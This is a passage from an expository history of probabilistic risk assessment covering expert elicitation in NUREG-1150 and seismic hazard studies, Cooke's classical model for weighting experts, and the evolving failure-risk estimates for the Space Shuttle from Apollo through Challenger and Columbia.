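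But counting every accident at full weight forever would also be wrong. The plants did change after 1979, and a forecast that ignored this would have been too pessimistic, as the later American record suggests. An analyst can answer Downer by separating two questions. The first is how well an estimate described the plants that existed when it was made, and here every accident at those plants counts, even if the fault was later repaired. The second is how safe the repaired plants are. Here the analyst may give credit for a repair, but only if new evidence supports it, such as a decline in the same kind of precursor.

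The precursor programme lets analysts make that check without waiting for another core melt, but only for hazards that produce partial failures often enough for them to count. Diesel generators fail somewhere every year, so analysts can see whether a repair has helped. A site that faces one overwhelming flood in a thousand years may have no partial failures beforehand, and its owner's confidence in a new sea wall will depend mainly on another estimate of wave height.

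## Structured expert judgment in reactor and earthquake studies

Reactor analysts also lack data on many events inside a plant, and the *Reactor Safety Study* filled such gaps with engineers' opinions. Its successor, NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, obtained opinions through a formal procedure called expert elicitation and recorded the experts' reasons.

Reviewers of the first draft of NUREG-1150, which appeared in February 1987, called its polling of experts "seriously flawed", so the study team redesigned the procedure and repeated it. Nine specialists then reviewed the second draft. Herbert Kouts, who had sat on the Lewis Committee, chaired the group, and Norman Rasmussen was a member. Taylor (1990) sent the group's findings to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

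### From a question to a distribution

The team put its most important unanswered questions to seven panels. One panel dealt with the frequency of core damage, and the other six considered what happens after the core starts to melt, where data were scarcest. The NRC listed fourteen such issues for four of the panels, including how much hydrogen the melting core would produce, how far the pressure would rise when the reactor vessel broke, and what pressure the containment could withstand.

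The team looked for panel members in national laboratories, universities, government and industry. Specialists in elicitation first trained them to state probabilities. Other specialists then presented the evidence on each issue, so that everyone started from a similar level of knowledge. The experts had several weeks to read, consult colleagues and run their own calculations. Each then met privately with an interviewer to give an opinion, usually as a probability distribution, and had to document the reasoning behind it.

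Difficult questions became easier when the team split them up. Nobody has much basis for a direct estimate of the chance that a containment bursts when molten fuel breaks out of the vessel. But one panel can estimate the pressure that the accident would produce, and another the pressure that the building can take. The probability of failure is then

P(failure) = P(pressure > strength)

Suppose the first panel expects a pressure of 90 pounds per square inch, the second expects the building to withstand 130, and both estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The margin between them averages 40, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28, so the building fails about 8% of the time. The 130 is NUREG-1150's median strength for the containment at Surry. The *Reactor Safety Study* had used 80, which would raise the probability of failure to 64% in this example.

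The team combined the answers by averaging the distributions, giving every member of a panel equal weight. It then drew values from the averaged distributions by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each distribution into slices of equal probability and takes one value from every slice. A limited number of runs can therefore cover the whole range, including the extremes. As in the *Reactor Safety Study*, the reported uncertainty was the spread of the results.

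This required thousands of calculations of how much radioactivity would escape, and the detailed computer models were too slow to run that many times. The team ran them perhaps 10 or 20 times per plant, fitted simplified equations to the results, and used those equations for the rest. The Kouts committee accepted this method for estimating uncertainty because the error it introduced seemed small compared with the disagreement among experts.

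### Core damage at the five plants

NUREG-1150 gave the following core damage frequencies per million reactor-years. They leave out earthquakes and fires, which the team analysed only for Surry and Peach Bottom.

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Sequoyah | 12 | 37 | 57 | 180 |
| Zion | 110 | 240 | 340 | 840 |
| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |
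| Grand Gulf | 0.17 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, average | 10 | 50 | not given | 250 |

The first three are pressurized-water plants and the last two are boiling-water plants. Zion's median is 200 times Grand Gulf's. About 85% of Zion's mean frequency came from the risk that losing one cooling-water system would make the seals of the main coolant pumps leak. The owner promised repairs, which the analysts expected to lower the mean to about 50 per million.

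Surry and Peach Bottom were also the two plants in the 1975 study. Surry's median had fallen from 60 to 23 per million, and Peach Bottom's from 29 to 1.9. NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the report that compares the plants, attributes the reductions to changes in the plants and in the analysis. Surry's owner had connected safety systems between its two reactors so that each could back up the other. This more than offset the newly recognised pump-seal leaks, which had raised the estimated frequency of small losses of coolant tenfold. At Peach Bottom, operators could now release pressure from the containment, and newer calculations showed that the reactor would produce less power after a failed shutdown than analysts had thought.

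The uncertainty ranges had hardly changed, although the new study analyzed the listed uncertainties more carefully. At Surry the 95th percentile was 5.8 times the median in the 1975 study and 5.6 times in the new one. At Peach Bottom the ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.8. The Lewis Committee had called the old ranges greatly understated. If the committee was right, most of the missing uncertainty must come from things that neither study included in its calculation.

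The Kouts committee named several: accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, sabotage, harmful actions by operators who misread the situation, and poor management. It advised caution about any core damage frequency much below 10 per million, and the NRC printed that warning under its charts. The median and mean core damage frequencies for Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf are all below 10 per million.

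### What the reviewers accepted and doubted

The Kouts committee urged the NRC to publish the study quickly. It preferred formal elicitation to the informal judgments that individual analysts usually made and did not always document. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories and its partners, also counted the procedure among the study's major contributions, though Sandia had led the work.

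The committee's report shows how far estimates can diverge without such a procedure. Two teams, working without an expert panel, estimated how often operators would fail to inject a neutron-absorbing liquid after the control rods had failed to stop the reactor. The team for Peach Bottom put the probability at 0.02, and the team for Grand Gulf put it at 0.0001, 200 times lower. Yet failure should have been more likely at Grand Gulf, because its operators had to fetch keys first and the analysts assumed two operators there, compared with three at Peach Bottom.

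The committee thought the panels contained too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience. Many experts had to supply several thousand numbers each. Three experts were asked whether hot gas would rupture a pipe before the vessel failed, but only one gave a probability distribution. The other two gave written statements, such as that the pipe would always fail if it got hot enough, and the committee could not see how the team had turned these into probabilities. The committee was also uneasy that the team had asked experts how the pump seals would behave, which an experiment could have shown.

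The largest disagreement concerned Peach Bottom. Some experts thought that molten fuel reaching the steel shell of the containment would almost always burn through it, and others thought it hardly ever would. About 90% of the deaths that the study calculated for the plant depended on this question. If three experts say 95% and three say 5%, their average is 50%, which none of them believes, and replacing one sceptic with a pessimist raises it to 65%. The committee concluded that the result depended critically on who sat on the panel, and asked for research to settle the question.

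### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The choice of panel members mattered most for earthquakes. An analyst needs a seismic hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed any given strength. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so in the 1980s two programmes used experts to interpret the sparse data. The NRC funded one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran the other for the industry. The NRC staff considered both equally valid, so NUREG-1150 calculated earthquake risk separately with each programme's hazard curves.

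| Core damage from earthquakes, per million reactor-years | Livermore | EPRI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, mean | 116 | 25 | 4.6 |
| Surry, median | 15 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Peach Bottom, mean | 77 | 3.1 | 25 |
| Peach Bottom, median | 4.4 | 0.71 | 6 |

The choice of study changed the ranking of dangers as well as the total. Livermore's curves put the mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes above that from all internal faults together at both plants, while EPRI's put it below. An owner deciding whether to strengthen the building or improve the pumps would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the study used.

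The Kouts committee traced most of the gap between the EPRI and Livermore results to their models of how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI used three models. It gave half the weight to the one that best fitted the data, which included nearly 600 recordings from the eastern United States, and a quarter to each of the others. Livermore had five experts assign weights to eight models and averaged their answers. Four of them gave no weight to a model called G16-A3, but the fifth, who had devised it, gave it all of his. It therefore received 20% of the total weight, which the committee identified as the main reason for Livermore's higher and more uncertain results.

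A hypothetical example shows how much one member of five can do. Suppose four experts think that destructive shaking reaches a site once in 100,000 years, and the fifth thinks once in 1,000 years. The average is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 ≈ 0.0002

or about once in 4,800 years. The fifth expert supplies 96% of it, while the median of the five opinions stays at once in 100,000 years. This is why the two studies differed much more in their means than in their medians.

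One of the nine reviewers, John Taylor, worked for EPRI, whose study comes out better in this account, but the weights were on record and the arithmetic is easy to check. Whether the average was wrong is harder to judge. The expected frequency should reflect the lone expert's view if there is a 20% chance that he is right, but he had 20% of the weight because the panel had five members. On a panel of ten, he would have had 10% if nobody else agreed with him. An equal-weight average treats the make-up of a small panel as a measure of how likely each view is to be true, and nobody had chosen Livermore's panel with that in mind.

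Livermore repeated its elicitation in the early 1990s with more discussion and closer questioning of the experts. Its mean hazard estimates fell substantially towards EPRI's, and much of the fall came from the better elicitation method.

### The 1997 committee's rules

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to prevent such conflicts. Robert Budnitz, another veteran of the Lewis Committee, chaired it, and its members included George Apostolakis, who had served under Kouts. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that many of the main pitfalls in these studies are procedural rather than technical.

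Their main rule distinguishes proponents, who argue for a particular model, usually their own, from evaluators, who weigh all the credible models, including those they dislike. Livermore had asked its experts to evaluate, but one of them in effect acted as a proponent. Under the new rules, he could have argued for his model and answered the other experts' questions, but his input would have counted as an evaluation only if he had seriously considered the alternatives. The person running the study could give less weight to an expert who refused to consider them.

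The committee also defined what the final distribution should represent: "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had done the study themselves. Somebody had to take responsibility for that distribution, and independent reviewers had to check how the team had reached it. The effort could vary with the importance of the decision:

| Study level | How the team obtains and weighs expert views |
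|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator, one person or a small team, reviews the literature and assigns the weights |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and specialists to understand their models and data |
| 3 | The integrator also brings them together to debate in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators assigns the weights, and a facilitator runs the discussions and combines the results |

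The rules improved the procedure, but studies that followed them could still be disputed. Switzerland's nuclear plants paid for a level 4 study, which in 2004 gave much higher hazards than earlier work had. Klügel (2005), who worked for one of the plants, objected in *Problems in the Application of the SSHAC Probability Method* that the procedure accumulates experts' uncertainties without testing their models against data. In the United States in 2012, a single level 3 study with government and industry sponsors replaced the two rival models of where eastern earthquakes start. This removed the disagreement but did not show that the agreed answer was correct, because the rules are designed to represent informed opinion faithfully, even if that opinion is wrong.

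### How often experts are surprised

People's uncertainty ranges are usually too narrow. For *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to factual questions. About 43% of the true answers fell outside the ranges, when 2% should have. After the students saw their results and tried new questions, 23% still fell outside.

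Expertise does not reliably prevent this. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, described seven prominent geotechnical engineers who predicted how much more earth a test embankment could carry before it collapsed. Each gave a range that he considered 50% likely to contain the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. A single embankment is weak evidence about engineers in general, because something unusual in the clay could have misled all seven. But members of a panel advising on a reactor can also share such errors, and averaging their answers does not remove them.

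### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts on questions with known answers, which NUREG-1150's team never did. He described the method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) and called it the classical model because it scores experts the way a classical statistician would test a hypothesis.

Each expert answers the questions of interest and also a set of seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For every quantity the expert gives three values: one that he thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the shares observed over N seed questions. The mismatch is

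I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is near 1 for a close match and near 0 for a poor one.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst takes a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin on both sides. If rᵢ is the share of that range in the expert's interval i, the information score is

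K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to C × K, and it is zero if C is below a chosen cutoff. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. For simplicity, let every background range run from 0 to 100 and every median be 50. Expert A always gives 30 and 70 as his outer values, B gives 40 and 60, and C gives 45 and 55. C's intervals then take up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the range, so his information score is

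0.1 × ln(0.05 / 0.45) + 0.9 × ln(0.45 / 0.05) ≈ 1.76

A perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers in the four intervals.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 82% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 18% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.76 | 0.04% |

C is the most precise expert but gets almost no weight, because half the answers fell outside his 90% ranges. Information scores differ by a factor of about 3 between A and C, but calibration scores differ by a factor of 7,000. Cooke intended precision to help an expert only if his ranges also contain the truth about as often as he claims.

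With performance weights, a dissenter's influence depends on their record. Suppose two of these experts think an accident occurs once in 100,000 years and the third thinks once in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about once in 2,900 years, whoever dissents. With performance weights, it is about once in 1,200 years if the dissenter is A, who has a good record, but once in 96,000 if it is C, who has a bad one.

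The scores are also noisy. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the calibration score C is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts would therefore get scores at least a factor of five apart about 20% of the time, and the method would weight them very differently even though they are equally well calibrated. Bad luck could explain expert B's score of 0.10, but almost certainly not expert C's score.

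### Whether the weights work on new questions

Experts in real studies often do about as badly as B and C. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 320 experts in 33 studies, all answering questions from their own fields. Of these, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels varied much less than the real ones, but they should have varied as much if luck explained the differences.

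It is unclear whether performance weights beat equal weights. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, reviewed 45 panels and found that performance weights generally did better, but they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable to performance weights would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

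Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, so the expert gets extra weight when tested on that question. Later tests held back larger groups of questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for many different splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

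This is good evidence that the weights carry over to similar questions. But it comes from the method's developers, who measured success by the same product of calibration and information that the method uses to set its weights. Much of the gain came from narrower distributions, since equal-weight panels are often fairly well calibrated but vague. A user who mainly fears underestimating a disaster may reasonably prefer the wider distributions of an equal-weight panel.

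The seed questions also can't directly test the very small probabilities that a risk analyst needs. Twenty questions with 90% ranges can reveal an expert whose ranges miss the true answer far too often, but checking whether events that he rates at 1 in 20,000 happen that often would take many thousands of such predictions.

Performance weighting therefore requires seed questions similar enough to the target questions that doing well on one predicts doing well on the other. A joint project of the European Commission and the NRC came close to this in the 1990s when it asked experts how a radioactive plume would spread. Researchers had released harmless tracers and measured their concentrations downwind, so the seed and target questions involved the same physical process and similar distances. For the steel shell at Peach Bottom, the nearest equivalents were small-scale experiments with molten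 material, and for a large earthquake in the eastern United States, they were recordings of smaller ones. The analyst has to judge whether experts who predict the small cases well will also predict the large one well. Cross-validation can't check that judgment because it uses only questions with known answers.

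## The Space Shuttle's changing failure estimates

When NASA planned the Moon landings, it had as little experience of disasters as the reactor industry had, but its managers trusted engineers' judgment about individual parts and chose not to combine those judgments into an overall probability. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews. That record allows a direct check on the estimates made during the program.

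### Apollo and the retreat from numbers

The usual explanation for NASA's attitude is a calculation from the Apollo years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that General Electric did a full numerical risk assessment of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's Administrator thought the figure could do irreparable harm if it became public, and disbanded the effort. The account comes from Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer at the time. Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, also recalled throwing the numbers out.

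The 5% figure is much less certain than the retreat from using probabilities. It rests on what Cohen remembered about two decades later, and in NASA's guide to PRA the story begins with the words "Legend has it". The evidence for the retreat is a 1985 document in which NASA's analysts wrote that the Shuttle programme had decided early on not to use probabilities in design.

If the 5% estimate was reported accurately, it was far too pessimistic. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven returned. If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes in seven attempts would be about 1 in 10 million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) attribute the pessimism to conservative inputs for the subsystems. For example, a mission that needs 100 steps to go right, each with a 99.9% chance, succeeds 90% of the time. If a cautious analyst assumes 97% for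 each step, the calculated chance of success falls to 4.8%. Some of the gap may also reflect real improvement, since engineers kept changing the spacecraft after the early studies.

NASA turned instead to failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part could fail and rank the worst result. Criticality 1 meant a threat to the crew or the vehicle, Criticality 2 a threat to the mission, and Criticality 3 anything less. An R was added if the part had a backup. This method can expose a dangerous part early enough to redesign it, but it treats a Criticality 1 failure expected once in 50 flights the same as one expected once in a million. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explained in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that such qualitative results made it hard to set priorities among risks and impossible to add them up.

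### The estimates before Challenger

In 1969, NASA's planners called for the Shuttle to be about as safe as commercial jets. The program needed political support, and NASA promised that the Shuttle would fly often and cheaply. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum that under this pressure some people "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed the risk at whatever level seemed acceptable.

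NASA still had to estimate the Shuttle's chance of failure for launches carrying nuclear material. The Galileo spacecraft, bound for Jupiter, carried plutonium to generate electricity, and a presidential directive required a safety review before any such launch. The reviewers needed to know how likely a Shuttle was to explode and scatter the plutonium.

The J. H. Wiggins Company did the first of these studies between 1979 and 1982. It found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 and once in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the contract objected that the data included motors 10 to 20 years old, and told the company to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. It also asked for a second case of 1 in 10,000, citing improvements made for crewed flight. IEEE Spectrum reports the study's result for the whole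 vehicle as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, although two boosters at 1 in 1,000 each would alone make the risk 1 in 500.

Teledyne Energy Systems reanalysed the data for the Air Force in 1983. William Colglazier and Robert Weatherwax, who wrote the analysis, found "no quantitative justification at all" for the lower numbers and concluded that the boosters' track record suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Weatherwax's estimate as 1 in 35 per flight.

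Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, counted failures across all earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the count included early flights of new designs. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. These figures are for a single rocket, and the Shuttle used two boosters, so its risk per launch was about twice as high.

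NASA's Johnson Space Center published its own analysis in 1985. It classed a fracture of the booster's case or joints as "remote", which a separate table equated with 1 in 100,000. Management's famous figure was therefore the probability of just one kind of booster failure in this analysis. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, applied it more broadly at a congressional hearing five weeks after the Challenger accident. He called 1 in 1,000 "probably a little pessimistic" and gave the risk as 1 in 100,000, which he described as "our design objective". Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations at NASA, gave the agency's old estimate as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, so management may never have agreed on one number.

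| Source of the estimate | Risk of loss per flight | Basis | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silveira | 1 in 100,000 | Design objective and judgment | 1 in 4,000 |
| Wiggins Company | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Rocket history, lowered at the sponsor's direction | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reported | About 1 in 100 | Judgment | 22% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | Rocket history | 52% |
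| Ullian's count, adjusted by Feynman for mature rockets | 1 in 25, boosters only | Rocket history | 64% |

NASA's reasons for setting the higher figures aside had some merit. Old rockets included designs that engineers had since corrected, and crewed vehicles got closer inspection. But going from the historical rate to 1 in 1,000 required an improvement by a factor of about 17 to 29, and the committee offered no calculation to support it. The Johnson analysts added that testing enough hardware to confirm such low probabilities was impractical, which explains why NASA lacked evidence for a low figure but is not itself evidence for one.

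The policy also kept NASA from collecting better evidence. Its engineers did not record how long individual Shuttle components had been running, partly because the bookkeeping was expensive. So Benjamin Buchbinder, who managed the agency's new risk programme after Challenger, started with little of the data his analysts needed.

### Challenger and Feynman's appendix

On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the Shuttle's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through both rubber O-ring seals in a joint of the right-hand booster. The launch took place in record cold, and damage to the seals on earlier flights had been linked to low temperatures. Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and wrote his paper as an appendix to its report.

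Feynman began with the thousandfold gap between managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could fly a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. If the risk were that low, he argued, the flights should have been almost free of trouble, but they had produced near failures. He also pointed out that NASA officials were inconsistent, because they refused to use the history of solid rockets on the grounds that crewed flight relied on judgment rather than numerical probability, but then cited the historical success of crewed flights as proof of safety.

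Feynman's main example was the damaged O-ring seals. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams were designed not to crack at all, but where one cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The crack shows that the builders misunderstood something, so the remaining two-thirds of the beam is not a safety margin. NASA also had a formula for the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data, and some measured erosion was twice as deep as predicted.

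Officials took the safe return of flights with damaged seals as a reason to accept more such flights. Feynman likened this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including each of the last ten. If each of those 14 flights had carried a one in six chance of disaster, the chance of all of them surviving would have been 8%. Their safe return is some evidence against a risk that high, but not enough to exclude it at the usual 95% level. It is even weaker evidence about the risk of launching in colder weather than any of those flights had faced.

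Feynman then asked whether NASA had treated the main engines any better. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one further surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so that is

500 / 250,000 = 1 in 500

per engine per mission, before adding any problem that engineers already knew about. The manufacturer's engineers put the total at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and their managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100. Three failures in the second half of the running time come to 1.2 per 100 missions for each engine, which is close to the consultant's figure, though some failures would only have shut an engine down.

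The rules for certifying the engines had loosened as well. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's blades, NASA began to count only a complete fracture, arguing that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true, but complained that the new rule turned a question of flight safety into one of maintenance before anyone had shown how fast the cracks could grow.

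### How much one accident could settle

The loss of Challenger was very strong evidence against management's figure. A first loss on the 25th flight is nearly 800 times more likely if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. A manager who was 99% sure of the 1 in 100,000 figure before the accident should have been about 89% sure of the 1 in 100 figure after it.

The accident did much less to separate the higher estimates from one another. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is

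(1 − p)²⁴ × p

where p is the risk per flight. That gives 0.0079 for a risk of 1 in 100 and 0.0080 for a risk of 1 in 10, so the record fitted both almost equally well. It fitted Weatherwax's 1 in 35 better, at 0.014, but a factor of less than two is weak evidence.

People at NASA still disagreed about PRA after the accident. George Rodney, then NASA's head of safety and reliability, told IEEE Spectrum that for every believer in PRA at the agency, he could find ten people equally convinced that its supporters had oversold it.

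### The assessments of the 1990s

In December 1988, Planning Research Corporation finished another study for the delayed Galileo launch. It put the chance of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, with a factor-of-two uncertainty. NASA's estimate was now within about a factor of two of Weatherwax's.

The next major assessment, *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle* (Science Applications International Corporation, 1995), covered losses during normal operation and used a fault tree to divide the risk among subsystems. It organised the tree by what the vehicle has to do to survive, such as containing high-energy gas and debris, rather than starting from a list of parts. It put the overall risk of losing the vehicle at 1 in 131. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the boosters and main engines accounted for 90% of the risk during ascent. Within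 the boosters, the largest risk had moved from the joint that failed on Challenger, which had since been redesigned, to joints at the nozzle and the igniter.

A narrower study in 1998 lowered the estimated total risk to 1 in 234 per flight. The Shuttle's safe flights since 1988 could not have justified that reduction. It flew 68 times without a loss from its return to flight that year to the end of 1998, but this would happen about 42% of the time even if the risk were 1 in 78 per flight. The lower estimate therefore depended mainly on the analysts' models of the hardware, which largely left out the cause of the next accident.

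### Foam on the heat shield

Foam insulation covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed pieces that could damage the orbiter, but foam came off on most flights, and technicians repaired the heat shield afterwards. Managers came to treat the foam strikes as a maintenance problem, much as they had treated the cracked turbine blades. Johnson lists nine flights before 2003 with significant damage to the heat shield, though not all of it came from foam. The worst damage was on the second flight after Challenger, in December 1988, and that crew also landed safely.

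In October 2002, foam from a ramp near the front of the tank hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing at about 775 feet per second, according to the investigation board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now. Managers knew of the strike while the crew was in orbit and concluded it did not endanger the astronauts. The board found that a lack of sharp, high-speed images had hampered the evaluation. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

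The number of losses was again weak evidence for or against the latest estimate. If the risk was 1 in 234 per flight, there was a 31% chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights from the return to service through Columbia. The cause of the accident was more informative. When NASA's analysts later modelled debris in detail, they put the risk from debris alone at 1 in 250, nearly as high as the 1998 estimate for all hazards combined.

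When shuttle flights resumed in 2005, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 100, more than twice its estimate before the Columbia disaster (Broad, 2005, *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100*).

### NASA's last model

The final assessment was a full PRA covering ascent, orbit and entry. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and managers contributed, and outside specialists reviewed the method. The analysts used the Shuttle's own record to update general failure rates for many components.

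Hamlin and colleagues reported a mean risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The previous version of the assessment had estimated 1 in 67. Better foam, inspection in orbit and the possibility of rescuing a stranded crew explained most of the improvement.

| Cause of loss, 2009 model | Risk per mission | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Meteoroids and orbital debris hitting the orbiter | 1 in 277 | 31% |
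| Main engine failure | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Debris striking the heat shield during ascent | 1 in 840 | 10% |
| Crew error during entry | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
| Solid rocket motor failure | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |

Orbital debris, the largest risk in the model, had hardly come up in the debates of the 1980s. The model left out spacewalks, hazards from payloads, and most work on the ground.

Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their result "highly agrees with flight history", since two losses in 129 flights is 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the 1 in 65 is an average over three decades of changing hardware, while the 1 in 85 applies to the vehicle as it was in 2009. The analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model. The low estimate for the solid rocket motors, which is below what Feynman thought attainable, also had little direct support.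 NASA flew 220 boosters after Challenger without losing a vehicle to one, which by the rule for zero failures shows only that the risk per booster was probably below about 1 in 73.

### Estimating the early flights in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts applied the model to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) concluded that the risk had fallen by almost a factor of ten over 30 years. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), citing Hamlin's paper, gives the risk as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last, in 2011. A newspaper account quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Ejection seats probably explain the difference between the two estimates for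 the first flight. The first four flights carried two astronauts with working ejection seats, and a follow-up article, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling the seats among the changes that increased the risk.

If the risk was about 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing no more than one was about 27%. The record is therefore compatible with the retrospective estimate of 1 in 10, but also with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The case for 1 in 10 depends on later knowledge of the hardware, and hindsight may inflate the estimate, because analysts who know that a joint burned through will tend to give that failure a high probability.

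Some of the risks discovered later were unrelated to either accident. Orr, who had worked on the Shuttle's flight software, described a timing error in the commands that separate the boosters and fuel tank. He estimated a 1 in 6 chance that it would have affected a flight in June 1984, which would have left the crew about four seconds to switch to the backup computer system. The launch stopped on the pad for another reason, and engineers found the error before the next attempt. Feynman had singled out the software team's checking for praise, and the team did find many such errors, but more than 300 errors, large and small, remained in the code when Challenger flew.

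Hamlin found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger, and then dropped suddenly after the accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more foam came off, and the risk rose by about 80%. NASA's most optimistic PRA estimate, 1 in 234, dates from about the same time.

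Benjamin and colleagues also used the model to calculate the risk that a competent PRA would have given before Challenger. They replaced the risks that the two accidents had revealed with the much lower values of later years, and estimated that the true risk was about five times the PRA's figure. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the PRA would have given about 1 in 50, which would have discredited the estimate of 1 in 100,000 but still left out most of the risk.

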